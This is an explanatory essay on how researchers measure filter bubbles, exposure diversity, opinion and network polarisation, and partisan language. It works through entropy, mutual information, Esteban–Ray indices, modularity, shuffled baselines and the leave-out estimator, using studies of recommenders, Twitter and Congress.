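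The claim that everyone thinks alike is also about beliefs rather than exposure. If each person holds exactly one viewpoint, $H(V \mid U)$ is 0, so population diversity, $H(V)$, equals between-person difference, $I(U;V)$. For exposure, the two can differ because one person can see many viewpoints.

### More variety for each person, less overall

A recommender can broaden what each person sees and still reduce variety across the population. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, imagine four users who each consume a different item, A, B, C or D. A recommender then leads all four to consume A and B. Within-person entropy rises from 0 to 1 bit, population entropy falls from 2 bits to 1, and mutual information falls from 2 bits to 0.

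*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) reports something close to this from a randomised experiment at a large North American retailer, with 1.1 million users and 82,290 products. The retailer used collaborative filtering, which suggests items that people with similar histories viewed or bought. Sales were more concentrated on popular products than they were without recommendations, but the variety of each customer's purchases didn't necessarily fall and could even rise. People explored new kinds of products, but similar people explored the same ones. *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2009) had predicted this combination, which *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) calls the diversity paradox.

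Niche products at the retailer sold more than they would have without recommendations, but they lost market share because popular products gained even more. Entropy and the Gini coefficient depend only on shares, so both show a loss of diversity, although a maker of niche products might be happy with the result.

On Spotify, the changes went the other way. In 2019, the company ran a randomised experiment on 852,937 subscribers who had never played a podcast there. For two weeks, the control group's home screen offered the ten podcasts most popular among people of the same age band, gender and country, while the treatment group's offered ten that a model chose mainly from each person's music history. Among people who played at least one podcast, the average entropy of each person's podcast categories was 11.5% lower with personalised suggestions, while a measure of how much listeners differed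 from one another was 6% higher.

Holtz and colleagues call that second measure aggregate diversity, so *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) lists the result as a rise in diversity at the systemic level. But the measure is the average squared cosine distance between each listener's mix of categories and the average mix. It would be zero if everyone listened to the same wide range of podcasts, so it is a kind of beta diversity, not gamma. The evidence on population diversity is in an appendix, where the Gini coefficient of streams across the top 1,000 podcasts fell from 0.692 to 0.642. Listening therefore became less concentrated overall, at least when the researchers counted podcasts instead of categories.

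The within-person result is less secure. Personalised suggestions raised the number of people who played any podcast by 36%, so the listeners in the two groups weren't directly comparable. If people who played nothing are counted as having zero entropy, average entropy rises by 21% instead of falling. Holtz and colleagues are right not to count playing nothing as listening narrowly, and they estimate that entropy also fell among people who would have listened with or without personalised suggestions.

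The category tags are a bigger problem. The researchers split each stream evenly across a podcast's tags, so a person who plays one podcast with four tags gets the same entropy as a person who plays four podcasts in four categories. Some of the fall may be due to personalised suggestions having fewer tags, which Holtz and colleagues say they can't rule out. The tags also describe topics such as comedy and true crime, so the experiment provides little evidence about viewpoints.

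Some datasets don't identify people, so researchers can only use them to measure gamma. *Measuring Online Filter Bubbles* (Nikolov, Oliveira and colleagues, 2015) analysed 106 million anonymous clicks from Indiana University's network between 2006 and 2010. The websites people reached from social media had lower entropy than those they reached from search engines. Nikolov and colleagues point out that high collective diversity could in theory go with low individual diversity, and vice versa, so they also used Twitter posts and AOL search logs, which do identify users. They found a strong correlation between collective and average individual diversity in that data.

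They present this as indirect evidence of individual "social bubbles". It supports the idea that people who use social media see a narrower range of sites, but not that they see different ranges from one another. Diversity would also be low at both levels if everyone clicked through to the same few sites, which is homogenisation.

### Small samples look like bubbles

Suppose a large number of people all receive posts at random from the same pool, in which the four viewpoints are equally common. Nobody is in a bubble, and the true mutual information is 0. A researcher who calculates it from the posts each person saw will get the following on average:

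| Posts per person | Within-person entropy | Measured $I(U;V)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 0.02 |

With only one post observed per person, this population looks exactly like one of perfect bubbles. Small samples make the estimate of within-person entropy too low, as with the clicks in Park's news app. The pooled sample is large enough for $H(V)$ to be about right, so the mutual information is too high by about the same amount. Measured bubbles will therefore shrink if people start using an app more, even if the app's selection doesn't change.

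Nikolov and colleagues found that entropy depended on the number of clicks, and in a different way for each type of source, so they compared equal samples of 50,000 clicks a month, or 1,000 for news sites. Equal samples make the comparison fairer but don't remove the error from each score. Shuffling gives a better null baseline for mutual information. An analyst deals the pooled posts out again at random, keeping the number each person saw, then recalculates $I(U;V)$ and repeats the process many times. For ten-post feeds like those in the table, the shuffled average would be about 0.25 bits, and only the excess over that is evidence that people's exposure differs.

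The Spotify scores have a similar weakness. People who listened only because of the personalised suggestions played an average of about 1.5 podcasts, so their choices would have differed a lot by chance. The difference between the two groups' scores is more informative than either score alone.

### Unequal groups and heavy users

Mutual information also depends on the sizes of the groups. Suppose 90 people in 100 see only posts in favour of the driving charge, and the other ten see only posts against it. Nobody sees the other side's posts, yet $I(U;V)$ is 0.47 bits. With two equally isolated groups of fifty, it would be 1 bit. If the members of those two groups each got 12% of their posts from the other side, it would also be 0.47 bits, so the raw value can be the same for a completely isolated minority and for an even split with some exposure to the other side.

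Dividing by $H(V)$ gives the share of all variety that lies between people, which is 100% for the isolated minority and 47% for the leaky split. The ratio is undefined when everyone sees the same thing, since both terms are then 0. It can also be high when there is hardly any variety, so it is best to report it alongside $H(V)$.

The individual scores also need careful interpretation. In the 90–10 population, each member of the minority scores 3.3 bits and each member of the majority 0.15, although both groups are equally cut off. The score measures how much a person's exposure differs from that of the whole population, which is mostly the majority's.

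Heavy users raise a related problem. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara see 20 posts each, spread evenly over the four viewpoints, while Dan sees 940 posts that all share one viewpoint.

| Weighting | $H(V)$ | $H(V \mid U)$ | $I(U;V)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| By posts | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| By person | 1.88 | 1.50 | 0.38 |

*How to partition diversity* (2014), which sets out the general framework behind these measures, weights each community by its share of the whole. That makes sense for islands, but "people live in bubbles" is a claim about people, so weighting each person equally usually suits it better. Otherwise, Dan would count 47 times as much as Ana because he scrolls more.

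All three terms must use the same weighting. Averaging the four people's entropies equally but taking $H(V)$ from the pooled posts gives a mutual information of 0.34 − 1.50, or −1.16 bits, which is impossible. *Parametric and structure-aware information theory for multi-scale analysis of composition* (2026) explains that the gap between population diversity and average local diversity can't be negative for a strictly concave measure, and entropy is strictly concave.

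The same paper notes that many indices of residential segregation also measure this gap, with neighbourhoods in place of people. It shows that the gap can be split into a part between groups and a part within them. When each of the four people sees a different viewpoint, the gap is 2 bits. One bit comes from the difference between the two people who see arguments in favour and the two who see arguments against. The other comes from differences between people on the same side, such as Ana, who reads about clean air, and Ben, who reads about buses. Pariser's "unique universe of information" for each person includes both kinds of difference, whereas a population divided into two like-minded camps has only the difference between groups.

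## How polarisation is measured in opinions and networks

Mutual information treats all viewpoints as equally far apart. It gives the same score to two camps that disagree about the price of the driving charge and two that disagree about whether to have one. Measures of polarisation try to capture that distance, but researchers use the word "polarisation" for at least four things:

- **Spread:** how far apart people's opinions on an issue are.
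- **Clustering:** whether opinions gather in two camps with few people in between.
- **Alignment:** whether a person's stance on one issue predicts their stance on others.
- **Affective polarisation:** how much more warmly people feel towards their own political side than towards the other.

Different kinds of polarisation can change independently. *The Wasserstein Bipolarization Index* (Lee and Sobel, 2024) reports broad agreement among political scientists that affective polarisation has grown in the United States. But most of the studies it reviews that use American survey answers up to 2012 found no increase in the spread or clustering of opinions on policy.

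### Spread and clustering on one issue

Suppose 14 people rate their support for the driving charge from 0 to 10. In an even spread, two people choose each number from 2 to 8. In a shifted spread, everyone's rating is two points higher, so the ratings run from 4 to 10. In a split into two camps, seven people choose 3 and seven choose 7.

The usual measure of spread is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean:

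$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

The variance is 4 in all three cases, so it can't be used to distinguish two camps from an even spread. It also falls if two supporters at 6 and 8 both move to 7. Lee and Sobel count this as a failure, because a tighter camp should mean more polarisation.

To detect camps, researchers often use Sarle's bimodality coefficient. Without its correction for small samples, it is

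$$b = \frac{g^2+1}{\kappa}$$

Here *g* is the skewness, which measures how lopsided the distribution is, and κ is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean divided by $\sigma^4$. A bell curve scores 1/3, and two equal camps score 1, the maximum. But the coefficient ignores how far apart the camps are, so camps at 4.9 and 5.1 also score 1. *How to Quantify Polarization in Models of Opinion Dynamics* (2021) describes a simulation in which people repeatedly average their opinions with their neighbours'. The variance always falls to zero, but the bimodality coefficient settles above zero, so it would suggest lasting polarisation among people who have come to agree.

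The economists Esteban and Ray combined distance and clustering in an index they published in 1994:

$$P = \sum_i\sum_j \pi_i^{1+\alpha}\,\pi_j\,|y_i-y_j|$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the share of people who hold position $y_i$. In this index, a person's antagonism towards someone else depends on the distance between their positions (alienation) and on how many people share the first person's position (identification). The exponent α sets the weight of identification. *Revisiting the Measurement of Polarization* (Crespo and Raventós-Pujol, 2025) shows that α must be above 0 and at most about 1.6 for the index to satisfy Esteban and Ray's axioms. Many studies set α to 1. At α = 0, group size has no effect on antagonism, and the index becomes a measure of inequality.

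| | Mean | Variance | Bimodality | Esteban–Ray, α = 0 | Esteban–Ray, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 5 | 4 | 0.57 | 2.29 | 0.33 |
| Shifted spread | 7 | 4 | 0.57 | 2.29 | 0.33 |
| Two camps | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With α = 1, the two camps score three times as high as the even spread. With α = 0, they score lower.

The shift changes only the mean. Public opinion has moved a long way towards supporting the charge, but people are neither more polarised nor more alike than before. But if a poll asked only whether people were for or against the charge, and those at 5 didn't answer, the result would go from 6–6 to 10–2, which would look like growing agreement.

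Some researchers do want an index to respond to such a shift. Lee and Sobel propose one that measures how far people would have to move to form two equal camps at the ends of the scale. With squared distances, it falls from 0.51 for the even spread to 0.44 for the shifted one, because Lee and Sobel count agreement near an end of the scale as less polarised than agreement in the middle. They applied the index to a survey on compulsory COVID-19 vaccination in 11 countries. The United States and the United Kingdom ranked as the most polarised, and China, France and India as the least. France was less polarised than China with squared distances but more polarised with plain ones.

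A different weakness of the Esteban–Ray index is that it counts people as members of the same group only if they hold exactly the same position. Crespo and Raventós-Pujol start with three equal groups and move the people in the middle to positions very close to the two ends. Most people would say that polarisation has risen, but the index falls when α is 0.3 or more. The same problem would arise with the 14 people if they answered in decimals and the seven members of each camp all gave slightly different numbers, around 3 in one camp and around 7 in the other. The score at α = 1 would drop from 1 to about 0.14, less than half that of the even spread. Crespo and Raventós-Pujol suggest squaring the distance, which corrects the ranking in their example but not in the 14-person example. Researchers with finely graded data should therefore group similar answers before computing the index.

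### Alignment and dislike

Suppose half of a town supports a driving charge and half supports a new cycle lane. If the two stances are unrelated, a quarter of people support both, a quarter oppose both and the rest support only one. If the stances are perfectly aligned, half the town supports both and half opposes both. Each issue splits the town in half either way, so no single-issue index can detect the difference, but the correlation between the two stances is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

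Some studies instead use a consistency score, such as one described by Lee and Sobel that the political scientists Abramowitz and Saunders built from seven survey questions. Each person's score is the absolute difference between their number of liberal and conservative answers, so someone who always answers on the same side scores 7. But if every citizen of a country gave the liberal answer to every question, they would all score 7 too. A rise in the average score can therefore come from homogenisation as well as from division. Correlations are less prone to this problem, and the American results depend on the period. One study of correlations found little increase between 1972 and 2004, while another found an increase between 2004 and 2016.

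Affective polarisation concerns feelings about people, not policies. Researchers most often measure it with a feeling thermometer, on which survey respondents rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). If Ana rates her own party 80 and the other party 30, her score is the difference, 50. Ben rates his own party 60 and the other 10, so he also scores 50, although he dislikes the other party more. The two ratings are therefore worth reporting separately.

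Measures of affective polarisation also differ in the target of the feeling. *Affective polarization in a word* lists two alternatives to rating parties, which are rating their leaders and answering questions about social distance, such as how much a respondent would mind a family member marrying a supporter of the other party. *Political engagement and online political hostility among American X/Twitter users* uses ratings of six politicians and acknowledges that these capture feelings about party elites instead of ordinary supporters. *Estimating affective polarization on a social network* avoids surveys and measures whether people are more hostile to those they disagree with more, so a user who is equally hostile to everyone doesn't count as affectively polarised.

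### Scoring a divided network

Surveys are expensive, and platforms hold abundant records of who follows, reposts and replies to whom. Many researchers therefore measure network polarisation, the separation of users into two groups with few links between them. *Separating Polarization from Noise* (Salloum, Chen and Kivelä, 2021) describes the usual procedure. Researchers first build a graph in which each user is a node and a link joins two users if, for example, one has retweeted the other. The links should signal approval, because angry replies would link opponents. An algorithm then splits the graph into two groups, often by looking for the division that cuts the fewest links. Finally, a formula scores how separate the groups are.

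The simplest formula is the E-I index, which compares external links (between the groups) with internal ones. With the sign chosen so that a higher score means more separation, it is

$$EI = \frac{I-E}{I+E}$$

Suppose a graph has 20 links, of which eight join supporters of the driving charge to each other, eight join opponents to each other and four cross the divide. The E-I index is (16 − 4)/20, or 0.6.

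Modularity subtracts the share of internal links that would arise by chance:

$$Q = \sum_c\left[\frac{L_c}{m}-\left(\frac{d_c}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

Here *m* is the number of links in the graph, $L_c$ is the number inside group *c*, and $d_c$ is the number of link ends in that group. In the example, 80% of links are internal and chance would produce 50%, so modularity is 0.3. With two groups, modularity can't exceed 0.5.

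Random-walk controversy, which *Quantifying Controversy in Social Media* (2015) introduced, focuses on influential users. Researchers mark the users with the most links on each side. A simulated walker starts at a random user on a randomly chosen side and follows links at random until it reaches a marked user. Now take two walks, one that ended on side *A* and one that ended on side *B*. The score is the probability that both started on the side where they ended, minus the probability that both started on the opposite side:

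$$RWC = P_{AA}P_{BB}-P_{AB}P_{BA}$$

If 80% of the walks that end on each side also started there, the score is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.6. The measure is meant to capture how rarely ordinary users would come across prominent voices from the other side.

None of these formulas uses data on users' opinions. Researchers infer disagreement from a gap in the graph, but a gap can also appear because users post about different topics.

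### High scores from random graphs

An algorithm designed to split a network into two groups will return two groups even when the division is meaningless. Suppose Ana, Ben, Cara and Dan pair off at random, so that Ana is linked only to Ben and Cara only to Dan. The best split puts each pair in its own group. No links cross between the groups, so the E-I index is −1, the value for complete separation. The same problem occurs in larger graphs with few links per user, but it is less severe.

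Salloum and colleagues tested eight polarisation scores on 203 Twitter networks. The scores were modularity, the E-I index and a version of it that adjusts for group size, random-walk controversy and a version of it that marks a fixed percentage of users as influential, and three others based respectively on shortest paths, users at the boundary between groups, and the spread of opinions from influential users. Of the networks, 150 came from single hashtags during the 2019 Finnish parliamentary election, 33 from groups of hashtags on broader topics, and 20 from earlier work on random-walk controversy. The average network had about 4,000 users with three links each.

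The researchers then shuffled the links in each network, split the shuffled version again and recalculated the scores. One type of shuffle preserved only the number of users and links, while another also preserved how many links each user had. Shuffling should remove any real division between camps, but the scores often stayed high. For modularity, the boundary score and both versions of the E-I index, the number of users and links alone explained most of the original value in most networks. For the other four scores, the number of links each user had usually predicted the original value very well.

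Two hashtags show what this means in practice:

| Random-walk controversy | Observed | Shuffled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| #leadersdebate | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| #translaw | 0.68 | 0.74 | −0.06 |

The #leadersdebate network comes from a televised debate before the 2015 British election, and its plot shows two clear clusters. Randomly shuffling its links, while keeping the number of links per user the same, still produces about half its polarisation score. The #translaw network, from the Finnish election, has a higher raw score, but its shuffled versions score higher still. Salloum and colleagues attribute this to hubs, users with very many links, which stop the random walker before it can leave the side where it started. The raw scores therefore make #translaw look like the more polarised debate, although comparison with its shuffled versions gives no evidence that it was polarised.

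Their remedy is to subtract the average shuffled score from the observed one. To test it, they compared the scores with labels for whether each debate was polarised, most of which they assigned themselves after reading samples of tweets. The raw scores' performance ranged from 0.20 to 0.53, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is a perfect match with the labels. Subtracting the shuffled average improved performance by 38% to 220%, and every corrected score performed better than the best raw one. The choice of formula mattered much less after the correction, and the two versions of the E-I index were among the best.

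This is strong evidence for using a baseline, but the labels mix disagreement with dislike, because the criteria for a polarised debate included opposite opinions, harsh criticism of opponents and an "us-versus-them mentality". The data also come from one platform and mostly from one country's election.

Preti, Riondato and colleagues (2025), in *DSP*, generated random graphs and assigned users to groups at random instead of letting an algorithm find the groups. Modularity and the adjusted E-I index then averaged almost exactly 0, so their high scores in shuffled networks must come from the way the algorithm splits users into groups. Random-walk controversy still averaged about 0.08, because a walk that starts at an influential user ends there immediately. The plain E-I index reached 0.64 when one group had 90% of the users. Most links then join two members of the majority regardless of their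 opinions, so in such a network the 0.6 in the earlier example would be slightly less separation than chance predicts.

Preti and colleagues object to subtracting a baseline afterwards because different ways of shuffling give different answers. On several artificial graphs divided by design, the correction moved scores further from the right value. Their own measure, DSP, lets information start from any user and has an expected value of 0 when group labels are random. But on the Finnish networks they, too, used an algorithm to find the groups, and labels found this way depend on the links. DSP also separated polarised debates from the rest only about as well as random-walk controversy did. It is a better choice when the labels come from outside the graph, as legislators' party membership does. When an algorithm finds the groups, a researcher still needs to shuffle the links and split the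 graph again.

The choice of baseline also depends on the formula, because some indices already contain one. Bal and Bojanowski (2026) separate these indices from the others in *netseg*, a software package for these measures, so that users don't subtract a baseline twice.

### The echo-chamber plot

A division in a graph is better evidence of echo chambers if the researcher also knows what the users think. Cinelli, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2021), in *The echo chamber effect on social media*, estimated each user's leaning $x_i$ on a scale from −1 to 1, then calculated the average leaning of that user's contacts:

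$$x_i^N = \frac{1}{k_i}\sum_j A_{ij}x_j$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is 1 if user *i* has a link to user *j* and 0 otherwise, and $k_i$ is the number of links user *i* has. The researchers plotted each user's own leaning on the horizontal axis and the average leaning of their contacts on the vertical axis. If people chose contacts regardless of leaning, the contacts' average would be about the same for everyone and the users would form a horizontal band. Two echo chambers appear as two clusters, one at the lower left and one at the upper right.

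Cinelli and colleagues found two such clusters in Twitter data on abortion and in Facebook data on vaccines. They found a single left-leaning cluster on Reddit and a single right-leaning one on Gab, a lightly moderated network similar to Twitter. They suggest that Reddit and Gab may lack echo chambers, or that each dataset may come from inside a single one.

The researchers also count a single extreme peak in opinions as polarisation, although a population that shares one extreme view is homogeneous rather than divided. This result was more likely on Reddit because they analysed one subreddit (a forum on a particular subject) at a time. If left-wing and right-wing users gather in different subreddits, each plot will show one cluster even if the site as a whole is divided. Leanings were also available for only 15% to 20% of the Reddit users, compared with at least 90% on Twitter.

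The Facebook result may be exaggerated for a different reason. The researchers inferred users' leanings from the pages whose posts they liked, and linked users who had commented on the same post. People who like a page's posts probably comment on them too, so the two axes partly measure the same habit. The plots are good evidence of clustering in these datasets, but weaker evidence that one platform divides people more than another.

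### Chambers in a population without camps

Echo chambers can exist without two camps. If each of the 14 people in the even spread followed only those whose ratings were within one point of their own, everyone would hear from like-minded people, but opinions would still run evenly from 2 to 8. On the echo-chamber plot, the users would form a continuous diagonal band instead of two clusters.

*Segregation Before Polarization* (Zhao, Sasahara and Chen, 2026) simulates how a network can reach such a state and what may follow. The model has 500 users with opinions spread evenly from −1 to 1, each of whom initially follows about 15 others at random. At every step, a user sees posts from followed accounts and ten recommended posts, and the user's opinion moves towards the average of the posts within 0.45 of it. The user may also unfollow someone whose post fell outside that range and instead follow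 someone whose recommended post fell within it. Some users repost what they have seen.

The researchers track three quantities: the share of links between users with similar opinions, the similarity of opinions among each user's contacts, and the division of opinions across the whole population. If users change their opinions quickly, the population divides before the network does. If they change whom they follow faster than they change their opinions, like-minded neighbourhoods form first, while opinions across the population still vary widely. When opinion change and changes in whom users follow were about equally strong, recommending posts with similar opinions pushed the network towards forming like-minded neighbourhoods first.

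Without reposting, simulations in which neighbourhoods formed first almost always ended in consensus, whereas with reposting a significant proportion ended in two or more camps. Consensus is possible because neighbourhoods can overlap, so that a chain of small disagreements connects the two extremes and averaging gradually pulls everyone together. These proportions aren't forecasts, since Zhao and colleagues haven't calibrated the model to a real platform. They also chose the limit of 0.45 because models of this kind tend to produce two camps near that value.

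Zhao and colleagues compare the share of similar links with its value at the start, when roughly 40% of random links join users within 0.45 of each other. But if the population later reaches full agreement, every link joins similar users, so the share is 1 even though nobody is cut off from a different view. A high share at the end of a simulation could therefore reflect either echo chambers or consensus. Better evidence for echo chambers comes from earlier in the simulation, when most links already join similar users but the population still disagrees.

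## Telling polarisation apart from differences in topic

A gap between two groups' feeds can reflect political disagreement or just different interests. Suppose half of a town's residents live in the centre and half in the suburbs, and an audit finds that the two groups never see the same posts. People in the centre might see only arguments for a driving charge while people in the suburbs see only arguments against it, in which case the town is politically divided. Or people in the centre might read about the charge and people in the suburbs about a proposed football stadium, with both sides of each debate represented. The groups may then just have different interests. A measure that only records who saw which posts gives the same score in both cases.

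### Splitting the gap in two

To tell the towns apart, a researcher has to label each post with both a topic and a stance. Draw a post at random from everything the residents saw, and let *G* be the reader's group, *T* the topic and *S* the stance. Mutual information then measures how much topic and stance together reveal about who was reading, and the chain rule of information theory splits it into two parts:

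$$I(G;T,S) = I(G;T) + I(G;S \mid T)$$

$I(G;T)$ measures how much you learn about the group from the topic alone. $I(G;S \mid T)$ measures how much more you learn about the group from the stance once you know the topic, averaged over topics in proportion to how much people read about each.

| Centre sees | Suburbs see | $I(G;T)$ | $I(G;S \mid T)$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The charge, half for and half against | The stadium, half for and half against | 1 | 0 | 1 |
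| Both topics equally, always for | Both topics equally, always against | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Before you look at the post, it is equally likely to come from either group, so your uncertainty is 1 bit. When the groups follow different topics, you can identify the group from the topic alone. When they follow the same topics but take opposite stances, you can identify it only from the stance.

Comparing stances within each topic matters because pooling them across topics can hide differences between groups. Suppose both groups read equally about both topics, but the centre sees only posts for the charge and against the stadium, while the suburbs see only the reverse. Each group sees as many posts "for" something as "against", so a researcher who pooled the stances would find no difference between the groups, but $I(G;S \mid T)$ is still 1 bit. Comparing within topics also means that researchers don't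 have to decide which stance on the stadium is the left-wing one.

### Topics that only one group reads

Now suppose the centre sees only posts for the charge and the suburbs see only posts against the stadium. Every feed in town is one-sided, but $I(G;T)$ is 1 and $I(G;S \mid T)$ is 0, just as when both debates were balanced. The two groups saw no posts on the same topic, so their stances can't be compared, and the zero doesn't show whether they agree.

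Partial overlap causes a milder form of the problem. Suppose the centre does 90% of its reading on the charge and 10% on the stadium, the suburbs do the reverse, and the groups see opposite stances on both. $I(G;T)$ is 0.53 bits and $I(G;S \mid T)$ is only 0.47, even though the stances are completely opposed. The stance term can't exceed $H(G \mid T)$, the uncertainty about the group that remains once you know the topic, which is also 0.47 here. Dividing the stance term by this limit gives 100%, which describes the disagreement better.

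That percentage still needs to be reported with a measure of shared coverage. A simple one adds up the smaller of the two groups' shares for each topic, which gives 10% + 10% = 20% in this town. The 100% therefore depends heavily on the small part of each group's reading that concerns the other group's main topic. The people who do this reading may also be unusual, since the few people in the suburbs who follow the driving charge are probably the ones who drive into the centre.

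### Measuring partisanship from words

Many collections of text have no stance labels, so researchers often compare the words that groups use. The standard method comes from Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019), in *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, who studied speeches in the US Congress from 1873 to 2016. They imagine an observer who starts with no idea of a speaker's party and hears one two-word phrase. Partisanship is the probability that this observer will, on average, give to the speaker's true party:

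$$\pi = \tfrac12\sum_j q^R_j\,\rho_j + \tfrac12\sum_j q^D_j\,(1-\rho_j), \qquad \rho_j = \frac{q^R_j}{q^R_j+q^D_j}$$

Here $q^R_j$ and $q^D_j$ are the shares of phrase *j* in Republican and Democratic speech, and $\rho_j$ is the observer's belief that someone who says it is a Republican. The score π is 0.5 if the parties speak identically and 1 if they have no phrases in common. Clear differences in wording can still give a score near 0.5. Suppose there are only two phrases, and Republicans say "death tax" 60% of the time and "estate tax" 40%, while Democrats do the reverse. The score is then 0.52.

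The naive estimate of π, which plugs in the shares observed in the data, is far too high. The speeches contain 508,352 different phrases, many of which only a few people said in a given session. If one Republican says a phrase once and nobody else does, it looks like a perfect sign of a Republican. When Gentzkow and colleagues assigned speakers to parties at random, so that the true score was 0.5, the naive estimate was still far above 0.5. The size of the error also changed over time with the amount of speech. Taken at face value, the naive estimates would mean that congressional language was much more partisan in the past than it is now.

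The trouble is that each speaker's words are used twice, once to teach the observer which party says a phrase and again to test the observer. The leave-out estimator keeps the two apart:

1. Work out what share of a speaker's phrases each phrase makes up.
2. Set that speaker aside and calculate the observer's beliefs from everyone else's speech, ignoring phrases that only one person said.
3. Average those beliefs over the speaker's own phrases to get the probability given to the speaker's true party.
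4. Do this for every speaker, average within each party, and then average the two parties.

In symbols, where $\hat q_i$ contains speaker *i*'s shares and $\hat\rho_{-i}$ the beliefs calculated without *i*:

$$\hat\pi = \frac12\,\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}\hat q_i\cdot\hat\rho_{-i} + \frac12\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i\in D}\hat q_i\cdot(1-\hat\rho_{-i})$$

To see why this works, suppose three people each say a particular phrase once. Each person is equally likely to belong to either party, and the two parties' total speech is large and roughly equal.

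| The three speakers | Chance | Naive score | Leave-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from one party | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Two from one party, one from the other | 3/4 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Average | | 0.67 | 0.50 |

When the speakers divide two to one, the naive observer gives the majority party a probability of 2/3, which favours the correct party for two speakers and the wrong one for the third. With the leave-out method, an observer judging a majority speaker has heard the phrase once from each party and guesses 1/2. An observer judging the third speaker has heard it twice from the other party and gives the speaker's true party a probability of 0. On average, these low probabilities exactly offset the cases in which all three speakers come from one party by chance.

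When party labels were assigned at random in the congressional data, the leave-out estimate stayed close to 0.5. With the real labels, partisanship was low and fairly steady until the early 1990s, then rose sharply. Gentzkow and colleagues prefer an estimator that shrinks weak party differences towards zero and adjusts for characteristics such as the speaker's state. By that estimate, an observer who heard a one-minute speech (about 33 phrases) would have assigned the speaker's true party a probability of 54% in 1873–75, 57% in 1989–90 and 73% in 2007–09.

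To separate topics from wording, the researchers sorted phrases into 22 topics. Between-topic partisanship is the score of an observer who learns only which topic a speaker chose. Within-topic partisanship is the score when the vocabulary is limited to one topic's phrases, averaged over topics. The recent rise in partisanship came mainly from differences within topics, so the parties diverged more in how they talked about a topic, such as taxes, than in how often they talked about it.

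The scores for topic and for stance within a topic do not add up to the overall score. In the town where each group does 90% of its reading on its own topic and the groups see opposite stances, an observer who learns only the topic scores 0.82. One who learns the stance within a known topic scores 1, as does one who learns both. Even after subtracting 0.5 from each score, the parts are 0.32 and 0.5, which sum to 0.82, while the whole is 0.5. To say what percentage of a gap is due to topic, a researcher therefore needs mutual information, which does add up. Gentzkow and colleagues found that mutual information produced a similar trend over time for Congress.

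A difference in wording does not always reflect a difference in position. The gap between the parties in roll-call votes was about as large around 1900 as it is today, and it began its current rise around 1950, about forty years before partisan language began to increase.

### Tweets and television

Demszky, Garg and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Polarization in Social Media*, applied the leave-out estimator to social media. They collected 4.4 million tweets about 21 mass shootings in the United States between 2015 and 2018, and classed users as Democrats or Republicans according to which party's politicians they followed more. He, Mokhberian and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Polarized Topics Using Partisanship-aware Contextualized Topic Embeddings*, credit the 2019 paper as the first to measure polarisation topic by topic.

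Overall scores ranged from 0.517 to 0.547, excluding one shooting with tweets from only the first day. With random party labels, all the scores were close to 0.5, so the differences are real, though modest for any single word. Demszky and colleagues describe their scores as similar to or higher than recent scores for Congress. I would not give that comparison much weight, because the score depends on the vocabulary, and theirs included single words as well as two-word phrases.

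Within-topic partisanship was higher than between-topic partisanship for most of the shootings, and it rose over the period while between-topic partisanship stayed stable. The most divided topics were the shooter's identity and ideology (0.55) and laws and policy (0.54), and the least divided was news (0.51). Democrats were more likely than Republicans to use the word "terrorist" when the shooter was white, and less likely to use it when the shooter was a person of color. This difference in word choice is much closer to a difference in viewpoint than to a preference for one topic over another.

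The comparison between the two scores isn't quite fair, though. The researchers sorted the tweets into only eight topics, while the within-topic score was based on many words and phrases. Knowing which of eight topics someone chose usually reveals less than knowing which words they chose. The change over time is stronger evidence, because the number of topics stayed the same.

Hosseinmardi, Wolken and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for television news on a much larger scale in *Unpacking media bias in the growing divide between cable and network news*. They analysed 13.4 million segments of up to 150 words each from news programmes on six American channels between December 2012 and October 2022. To compare two channels' choice of topics, they calculated the difference in the share of airtime each channel gave to a topic, then averaged this across 24 topics. To compare language,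 they used the leave-out estimator within each topic, with channels in place of parties.

The three broadcast networks, ABC, CBS and NBC, chose similar topics and used similar language throughout. The cable channels moved away from them in both topics and language. Within topics, the language score for cable against broadcast started at about 0.54 and rose by about 0.016 on average, and by 0.025 for Fox News. Hard news contributed more to this rise than talk and opinion shows did.

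At the start, the cable channel Fox News already covered a different mix of topics from CNN and MSNBC, but when all three covered the same topic, its language differed from that of the other two no more than CNN's differed from MSNBC's. By the end, Fox News differed from them in both topics and language, while CNN and MSNBC had become more alike in both. A single score for "media bias" would not have shown that the difference in topics came first.

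Some of the measured difference in language may still be a difference in topic. On average, about 78% of the segments the classifier assigned to a topic belonged there. If the misclassified segments on Fox News and CNN were about different subjects, the estimator would count that as different language on the same topic. The 24 topics also covered only 55% of cable segments and 28% of broadcast segments, so the results are little evidence about the rest of the news.

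Presenters' verbal habits are another possible source of error. Hosseinmardi and colleagues removed the names of channels, programmes and hosts, but a presenter's favourite expressions would remain. In the study of Congress, the estimator sets aside everything a speaker said in a session. For television, it sets aside only one segment, so the presenter's other segments can still reveal the channel. To avoid a similar problem, He and colleagues used groups of outlets to train a language model to recognise partisan news. A model that only had to tell CNN from Fox would probably learn their writing styles instead of their politics.

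### Broad and narrow topics

Suppose the centre reads only posts that support the driving charge because it pays for buses, and the suburbs read only posts that oppose it because it would hurt shops. If the topic is "the driving charge", the groups read opposing views on the same topic, so $I(G;T)$ is 0 and $I(G;S \mid T)$ is 1. If the same posts are instead sorted into the topics "bus funding" and "city-centre shops", the groups read about different topics, so $I(G;T)$ is 1 and $I(G;S \mid T)$ is 0.

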